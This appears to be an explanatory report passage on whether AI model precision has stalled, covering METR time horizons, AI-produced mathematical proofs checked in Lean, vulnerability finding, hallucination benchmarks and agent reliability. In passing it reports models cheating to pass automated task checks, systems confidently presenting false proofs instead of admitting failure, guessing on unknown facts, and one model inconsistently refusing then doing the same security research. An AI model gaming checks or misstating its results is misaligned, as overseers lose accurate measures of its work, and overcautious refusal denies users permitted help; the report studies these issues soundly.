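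The experiment shows that an error rate per step doesn't have to doom a long chain, which is what LeCun's argument needs. But the conditions were very favourable. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out what to do. The task came already divided into tiny steps, a short description of the discs contained everything that mattered about the past, and the system could compare two answers exactly. On every step the right answer also has to be more likely than any particular wrong one, or voting makes things worse. (An ordinary program can solve the puzzle too, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose it to study reliability.)

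Where the voting happens also matters. Sinha and colleagues took majority votes on the final totals for their word lists, which only slightly increased the length of list the models could handle. In a long enough chain, nearly every attempt contains a mistake, so there may be no correct total to vote for. MAKER voted at each step, removing each mistake before the next step could build on it.

### METR's time horizon

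Much real work doesn't divide so neatly. When a programmer debugs a complicated system, each fix may reveal a problem that nobody could have listed in advance. METR's time horizon measures how models do on longer tasks of this kind.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. Each model tries every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs, and reads off the horizon, which is the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are. The model usually finishes them several times faster than a person. Solving 1,000 one-hour problems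 would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them separately.

The horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1, according to Lee. METR currently estimates that it has doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

### Is the failure rate constant?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that success falls with task length because a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need to do it. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. A model with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. If Ord is right, every doubling of the horizon means the failure rate per minute has halved.

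His model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column below applies Ord's model to the 50% figures. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate |
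|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) | 95 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) | 114 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) | 232 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) | 124 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) | 110 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 h |

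All six models fall short of the prediction. This is less decisive than it looks, because the intervals are wide and the models attempted the same tasks, but it suggests that success falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies. These models fail more often than expected on short tasks and less often on long ones.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from a different setting that also suggest success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. In October, the company's agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the failure rate per hour of task length were constant, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving about 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the estimate was 35%.

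A probable reason is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for a model. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came from random slips, nearly all the tasks would have mixed results. For many tasks, the outcome seems to depend on whether the model can do something the task requires, and neither reducing the rate of slips nor repeating the task and voting would change that.

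### Horizons at higher reliability

A 50% success rate is a low standard for anyone who wants to rely on a result. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success doesn't show reliability, and that there are no data for 95% or 99%. He is right that the choice of success rate matters, since the 80% horizons in the table are about four to ten times shorter than the 50% ones.

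However, METR reports that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. Reliability has improved along with ability, since the length of task a model completes four times out of five has kept rising, but the gap between the two horizons isn't closing. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but it doesn't publish a 99% figure. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

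Little is known about that range, and estimates for it depend on how they are extrapolated. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours. If its failure rate were constant, its 99% horizon would be about 15 minutes, but a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the model's 50% and 80% horizons, gives three or four minutes.

The 50% horizon has become hard to measure too. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks behind these figures. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert. Some models also find ways to pass the automatic check without doing the work. METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in mid-2026, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts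 out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of the three estimates reliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some of the abilities it measures are still improving exponentially.

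## What do the gains in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity show?

The best evidence against a general ceiling comes from fields where people can test a model's output without trusting the model. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program, and a security researcher can test whether a suspected flaw is real. Models made large gains in all three fields in 2026. It is harder to tell how much of the gains came from the models and how much from the checks.

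### From finding papers to settling problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected him. Bloom explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed, which was useful but wasn't new mathematics.

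In February 2026, 11 mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, with ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, of which only two were correct. Answer precision was therefore 20%, and the hallucination rate was 100% because the systems never reported failing to solve a problem.

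A model that OpenAI was still training did better. OpenAI thought six of the model's proofs were probably right, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one. Human experts had also worked alongside the model, and the rules barred them from contributing mathematical ideas.

Scores on FrontierMath more than doubled between the end of 2025 and September 2026, and models began to settle problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

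### Two counterexamples

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of one unit give four such pairs. Squashing the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements for large numbers of points that do essentially better than one by Erdős, which most mathematicians had not expected to be possible.

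Schneier and Rafi (2026), in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, explain why people had missed the counterexample. Most mathematicians were trying to prove the conjecture, and the counterexample uses algebraic number theory, a distant area of mathematics. Experts in that area would probably have found a counterexample if they had looked for one, but they had no particular reason to look.

In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that he posted it on X. The 1939 conjecture concerns functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that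 if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another function of the same type can always undo the first.

Checking the counterexample takes only algebra. You calculate the determinant and show that two different inputs give the same output, which means the function has no inverse. Finding the counterexample was hard because there were so many functions to consider.

### What a Lean proof is

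Few results are as easy to check as the Jacobian counterexample. Experts may spend months reading a long proof and still miss a mistake. Mathematicians therefore increasingly use Lean, a programming language for writing statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013 at Microsoft, where researchers wanted to prove that software had no bugs.

A textbook might call it obvious that the sum of two even numbers is even, but a Lean proof has to define "even", write the two numbers as *m* + *m* and *n* + *n*, and use proven facts about addition to rearrange the sum into (*m* + *n*) + (*m* + *n*). A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that every step follows from basic logical axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. If one step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof,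 however convincing it looks to a reader.

New proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already checked in this way. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives Mathlib as the main reason to choose Lean over the alternatives, and writes that AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers.

Translating mathematics into Lean used to be very slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year grant to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents did it in 11 days. Anthropic reports that people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote nothing in Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

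The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. The agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. Buzzard compiled the code himself and said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, since people already knew the theorem was true. The proof is still relevant to output precision, because a gap in any of the 29,500 theorems would have left it incomplete.

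The startup Axiom Math has since had its agents translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that its roughly 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines per page.

### Who solved Navier-Stokes?

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks, roughly, whether their solutions always stay smooth or can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found a case in which they break down. Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours.

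People were already close to an answer. In August Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had shown that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, can break down in finite time. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster described his progress with Alpöge on Navier-Stokes hours before OpenAI's announcement. Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

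OpenAI's model produced the proof the company announced, but the approach may owe a lot to people. That dispute is about the work's originality, not its correctness. OpenAI put the proof into Lean, and Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* quotes de Moura as saying that members of the Lean community also checked it with programs they had written. The proof passed these checks. Mathematicians still disagree about whether the theorem fully answers the prize question.

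OpenAI also published a 166-page paper. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, as saying the paper "is not written for humans". A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code and the paper don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the paper may not be reliable even though the code is.

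On 26 October OpenAI released two more major results. One proves the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn an infinitely thin needle, for any number of dimensions. Mathematicians had previously proved it only up to three. The other disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. OpenAI also said its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical basis. Outsiders can't yet check that 1,147-page proof, because OpenAI is keeping it private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

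### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs *s* for which its output is zero. The function's behaviour is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. Some zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2 and so lies on a single vertical line, called the critical line.

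In August 2026 Anthropic published *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function*, which names Claude as its author. It proves that, in the limit, at least two thirds of these zeros are on the critical line and don't coincide with one another. The previous record was 5/12, or about 42%, according to Claude's later version of the paper.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had worked on with Claude for about six weeks. By his account, he chose the direction and Claude did much of the technical work, including a key idea in an area he doesn't know well. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He released the proof only as Lean code, which is 17 million lines long.

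Buzzard had published four tests for proofs of this kind eight days earlier. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its library certified on 21 November that the proof passed all four:

1. The statement in the code really is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a version that experts had examined carefully.
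2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out cheating by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. One independent checker went through the whole proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, but the verdicts came from the checkers, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

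The independent checkers mattered because Lean has had bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows a tiny fake proof of the theorem that Lean marked as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. A fake proof is unlikely to fool several independently written checkers. One of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is consistent.

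### What 17 million correct lines require

If each line had the same independent chance of containing an error, as in LeCun's formula for long outputs, a model writing 17 million lines without any checks would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have a 50% chance of getting every line right. No one has shown that a language model is close to that accurate.

Claude didn't have to get every step right, because Lean can reject a wrong step as soon as the model writes it, and the model can try again. MAKER's voting on the Tower of Hanoi worked in a similar way, but Lean is a stronger check because it rejects an invalid step even if every copy of the model produces it.

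The finished proof shows how precise a model and a checker can be together. It is also stronger evidence than the Tower of Hanoi result against LeCun's claim that long outputs are bound to go wrong, because nobody gave Claude a complete strategy to follow.

### Hundreds of papers, partly checked

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers that an unreleased model had produced on 372 open problems. Fewer than half came with Lean code, so the collection helps show what such a model produces when no computer has checked every step.

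Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. One had a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. These 17 papers were 2.4% of the total. The share with mistakes is probably higher, because experts had hardly begun to read the papers.

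Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Sutherland as expecting most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about the results, called at least one of the best-known "a serious hallucination". That verdict could itself be wrong, so other models can't settle whether the results are correct.

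None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog. But Buzzard warns that people should test AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and that nobody had done so systematically for many of these papers. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, he estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said the code covered everything, but someone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that a computer had checked the main result would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

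### Programs with proofs

Programmers usually test code by running it on examples. Models have improved quickly at tasks with such tests, as the rise in METR's time horizon shows. But a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried, and METR found that models sometimes cheat on the tests.

*Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk from March, describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The translation passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved that the code was correct for every input. Testing could never establish this, because even inputs of just 16 bytes have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

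Proofs like this were too expensive for most software. De Moura told Superinteressante that at Microsoft, proving a program free of bugs cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. If models can do most of the proving, many more programs could have this guarantee.

A proof guarantees only that the program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it should do. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. For a large application, writing down everything users want may be harder than proving that the code does it.

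### Security flaws that come with a demonstration

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview brought a similar change to cybersecurity. In *Project Glasswing* (May 2026), the internet company Cloudflare describes testing the model on more than 50 of its own code repositories. Earlier frontier models had found many of the same underlying bugs, but they typically described a bug well and then stopped without establishing whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview could work out how several minor flaws combined into a serious one, then write and run a demonstration. If the demonstration failed, the model revised its explanation and tried again.

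This made its reports more precise. Cloudflare writes that if you ask a model to find bugs, it will find them "whether the code has any or not". Most models' reports were full of words like "possibly" and "potentially", and these tentative findings, each of which someone had to investigate, far outnumbered the solid ones. Mythos Preview produced fewer tentative findings and gave clearer instructions for reproducing the bugs. A working demonstration also shows that the flaw is real, which is the first thing a security team would want to know.

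False alarms didn't disappear. Cloudflare sets up its system to report too much because it would rather dismiss a false alarm than miss a real flaw. Code in C and C++ produced more false alarms than code in languages such as Rust, which prevent whole classes of memory error. Cloudflare chose to describe the model's abilities instead of benchmarking them, so its account shows what kind of improvement there was but not how large it was.

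The model still needed a lot of direction. It strayed from the task when Cloudflare asked it to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository, and did much better with a narrow question about one function and some background on the surrounding system. Although it had become better at finding flaws, it was still inconsistent about which tasks it would accept. It once refused to examine a project, then did the same research on the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment.

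A failed demonstration is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the flaw may exist even if the model couldn't exploit it. The check is good at confirming real flaws, but it can't show that a program has none.

### A caution from August

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi wrote in August 2026 that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". They sorted the results so far into counterexamples, such as the one to the Jacobian conjecture, and new uses of known techniques, such as the number theory in the unit distance result. They considered both kinds impressive but relatively easy to achieve. They had not seen a model build a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

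The Navier-Stokes result of September arguably fits their description, since it is a case in which the equations break down and it followed an approach that people had already introduced. The Riemann proof of November is harder to fit to that description, because it isn't a counterexample and generations of experts had tried to prove the hypothesis with every technique they knew. After that proof, "nowhere near as capable" no longer reasonably describes what models can do with a mathematician directing them.

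Schneier and Rafi's narrower point, about building new theories, is still unsettled. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to spend time explaining the "new ideas" in the Riemann proof, but a proof checker can't determine whether those ideas amount to a new theory. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard says no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Schneier and Rafi also guessed that models capable of truly novel mathematics would arrive "sooner rather than later", and the speed of events supports that guess.

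Their caution was about originality, which is separate from precision. A proof that only recombines old techniques can still be correct.

### How many attempts does a success take?

The published proofs are a selection. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that the Navier-Stokes effort cost $15 million. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about 100 years. By contrast, OpenAI says an average result in its October collection took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

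That figure covers only the results OpenAI published. The company says its model also failed to solve thousands of other problems, which it has not released. Sutherland thinks it should release them. The study by Khaitan and colleagues is more informative because it also reports failures. In that study, the model settled about one conjecture in ten.

With a good enough check, even a low success rate can lead to a reliable result. Suppose only 1% of a model's attempts at a problem are right. After 500 independent attempts, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one is right, and a perfect checker will pick it out. Without the checker, someone who takes the first answer will be wrong 99% of the time.

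The check has to be very good, though. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a range of problems, 100 of them are right, and the check accepts all the right ones:

| Share of wrong answers the check accepts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answer precision after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 10% | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
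| 0.01% | 100 | about 1 | 99% |

Even when a check catches 99% of mistakes, half of what it accepts here is wrong. Lean's checkers belong in the bottom row or below it, provided someone has confirmed that the statement is the right one. Test suites vary widely, and a reader's sense that a proof is convincing may be no more reliable than the check in the second row.

The gains depended on better models as well as the checker. A program that typed random characters would not produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in any feasible number of attempts. A checker is useful only when the model's chance of success is high enough that a feasible number of attempts will probably include a correct one. For problems like these, that chance was apparently too low in 2025 but high enough by late 2026. The models had improved in that time, and in OpenAI's case the improvement came with a sharp fall in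 pretraining loss.

These results are therefore strong evidence that models have not already reached a general ceiling. They also count against the stronger form of the imitation premise, that a model can't outdo the people who wrote its training data, because no one had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to imitate.

These gains provide much less evidence about the reliability of a single answer that nobody checks. Unchecked proofs seem to have become more reliable. Only two of the ten proofs in the First Proof trials in February turned out to be correct, whereas Sutherland expects most of OpenAI's October papers to be correct or fixable. But the two sets of problems were different, and OpenAI chose which papers to release.

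Data on the models' failures, which OpenAI's published papers leave out, could settle how much more reliable the models have become. Suppose there were 3,000 unsolved problems alongside the 372 in the papers, and that all the published solutions are right. The papers would be the same in either case, but the model's answer precision would be 11% if it wrote a false proof for each of the 3,000 and 100% if it reported each time that it had found no proof.

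## Has precision stalled where nothing checks the answer?

Most requests to language models come with no proof checker or test suite, so someone who wants a date, a summary of a court case or a better opening paragraph has to decide whether to trust the reply. If precision has hit a ceiling anywhere, it is most likely on requests like these. Some of the best models of late 2026 still guess more often than they abstain when they lack a fact. Agents remain erratic from one run to the next, and many readers find the models' prose as lifeless as before.

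### A test with a penalty for guessing

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests how often models guess, using a method described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated system wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and the firm tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. The models can't search or use tools, and they are told that abstaining is better than a wrong answer.

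Artificial Analysis reports accuracy, hallucination rate and a net score, which is right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions. The questions are hard, and the hallucination rate excludes those the model answered correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean half of the model's everyday answers are false.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but the first has a hallucination rate of 59% and the second has a rate of 4%. The first gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 questions, so its answer precision is about 72%. The second gives fewer than two wrong answers, so its answer precision is about 97%. You would have much better reason to believe an answer from the second model, even though both answer the same number of questions correctly.

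The figures below come from the original paper and from later results, including Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page and its October revision, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the net score. The last column is calculated from the other two and ignores partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Answer precision |
|---|---|---|---|
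| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 39% | 81% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57% | 86% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 53% | 88% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | about 55% | 50% | 71% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | about 59% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 36% | about 49% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 61% | 50% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | about 65% | 50% | 79% |

Google's models changed the most. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than the previous best model but guessed wrong on nearly everything it didn't know. The next release cut the hallucination rate by 38 points. By autumn 2026, the rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

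OpenAI's rate climbed to 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it then fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra in September, while accuracy rose by four points. The rate rose again to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

Anthropic went the other way for a while. Opus 5 answers more often when it is uncertain, which raised its rate by 14 points over Opus 4.8, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports. Opus 5.5 has the same rate as Opus 5 and almost the same rate as Opus 4.1 had in 2025. Answer precision still rose from 54% for Opus 4.1 to 79% for Opus 5.5, because the newer model had fewer questions to guess on.

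The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, so accuracy has probably improved more than the table shows. The models don't seem to have simply memorised the test, since scores on the published and private questions were almost identical across 86 models.

### A limit or a choice?

A technical limit wouldn't normally move by 40 points in one release and then partly move back. Rates also vary widely between models available at the same time. In *Bigger models are not the way*, the blogger arrowtsx (2026) lists June rates of 28% for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

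arrowtsx draws the opposite conclusion, that intelligence has "plateaued significantly". GLM-5.2 has about half as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro and came within four points of GPT-5.5 on a general index, and the post argues that very large models learn always to have an answer. But these models come from different companies, which trained them differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. A smaller model catching up also shows that smaller models are improving, which is an odd thing to find at a plateau.

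Developers have had a reason to train models to guess. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it blamed guessing on the way most tests are scored, as OpenAI's researchers had. It added that attempts that might fail are useful in some settings, such as writing code. Training a model to keep trying at problems where something checks the answer may therefore also teach it to guess at facts, where guessing does harm.

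Abstaining more can lower accuracy, though. Argon isn't among the three models with the highest net scores, so its accuracy must be below 50%. Even a model that knows little can have a very low rate. On one version of the results page, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

To abstain without losing right answers, a model has to distinguish questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. Carbon gives about 13 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Opus 5.5, but also about seven fewer right ones. The drop in right answers may come partly from gaps in Carbon's knowledge and partly from abstaining on questions it would have answered correctly.

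Abstaining more often doesn't increase the number of facts a model knows. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports a strong link between accuracy and size among open-weight models, which fits the memory limit Li measured. Still, the highest accuracy on the test rose from 39% in the original paper to 68% on the revised questions a year later.

Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 is the best so far, and most of the points it is missing come from questions it declined or answered only in part. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presents the score as a sign that frontier models are far from reliable, but a model that answered 54 questions correctly and abstained on the other 46 would get the same score without making an error.

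A low rate on this test may not carry over to other work. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed much less than its predecessor, but The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the model verified only about a quarter of the statements in the outlet's own fact-checking test, fewer than the older model.

The choice of measure matters just as much. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Artificial Analysis put the rates at 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Both sets of figures show the newer model hallucinating less, but they are so far apart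 that a hallucination rate means very little without an account of how it was measured.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably remove errors either. The Decoder reports a programming test in which Opus 5 scored 76.7% at its lowest effort setting and 89.8% at "high", but about 88% at the two settings above that. The testers found that the extra effort tended to produce more complicated programs with more mistakes.

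### Better agents, same inconsistency

Rabanser and colleagues gave AI agents a single reliability score that combines consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose quickly but reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and barely at all on GAIA, a test that involves browsing the web and handling files. The researchers call this an "industry-wide plateau", the most direct claim of a plateau that any measurement in this area supports.

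Among the parts of the score, calibration improved noticeably. Robustness to rephrased requests improved only modestly in the latest models, and many can still fail when a user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Most models coped well with technical faults such as a tool that timed out. Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to take similar actions on each run but in a different order.

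Consistency can stay flat while precision improves a lot, because failing a task every time also counts as consistent. For example, an old agent might pass 30 of 100 tasks every time, fail 50 every time and pass the other 20 half the time. A new agent might pass 70 every time, fail 10 every time and pass the other 20 half the time. Both score 0.8 for consistency, but the new agent reliably passes more than twice as many tasks.

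A more useful figure is the share of tasks an agent gets right on every attempt. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about spreadsheets and business reports correctly on all five attempts. On the other 37.5%, it got at least one of the five attempts wrong. That is a high failure rate for anyone who runs the task once and acts on the result, but it can't show a trend without the same figure for earlier models.

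The more worrying result from Rabanser and colleagues may be that, on GAIA, newer agents were no better than older ones at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some recent ones were worse. If an agent can't indicate which of its answers are wrong, users have to check all of them whether it is right 90% or 95% of the time, so accuracy can improve for years without saving them much checking.

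The study covers two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and uses a single agent program for each. Its newest models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't show whether the large drops in guessing later in 2026 came with steadier behaviour.

### Writing and advice

Essays and personal advice often have no answer key. In Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni defines objective intelligence as the ability to solve problems with clear boundaries and verifiable answers, such as finding a cube root. He defines subjective intelligence as the ability to deal with questions like how to live a good life, where it isn't clear what would count as a solution. He thinks developers can train the first but not the second, because you "can't minimize what you can't measure".

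Mastroianni finds the models' prose boring, though he finds no fault with their grammar and says his complaint isn't about hallucinations. When he occasionally asks the leading models to write one of his posts, they produce metaphors that don't quite hold together and phrases that sound insightful until you think about them. He cites three other writers who reached the same conclusion, and he sees no sign that the gap between the models' prose and good writing has shrunk since 2022.

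This is good evidence that skilled writers dislike what the models produce, but weaker evidence that the writing hasn't improved, because Mastroianni knows which texts came from a machine and admits he has a stake in the answer. A fair test of his claim would give readers unlabelled posts by him and by models released in different years.

The nearest thing at a large scale is Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies without knowing which model wrote each. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 ranked first for text and OpenAI's best model only tenth, although GPT-5.5 was close behind Anthropic's models on tests of professional skills. So readers' preferences can be measured, and they don't simply follow a model's ability at objective tasks. But Arena ranks models against each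 other, so the top model could still be a dull writer. Its users also vote on all kinds of requests, few of which call for prose that Mastroianni would want to read.

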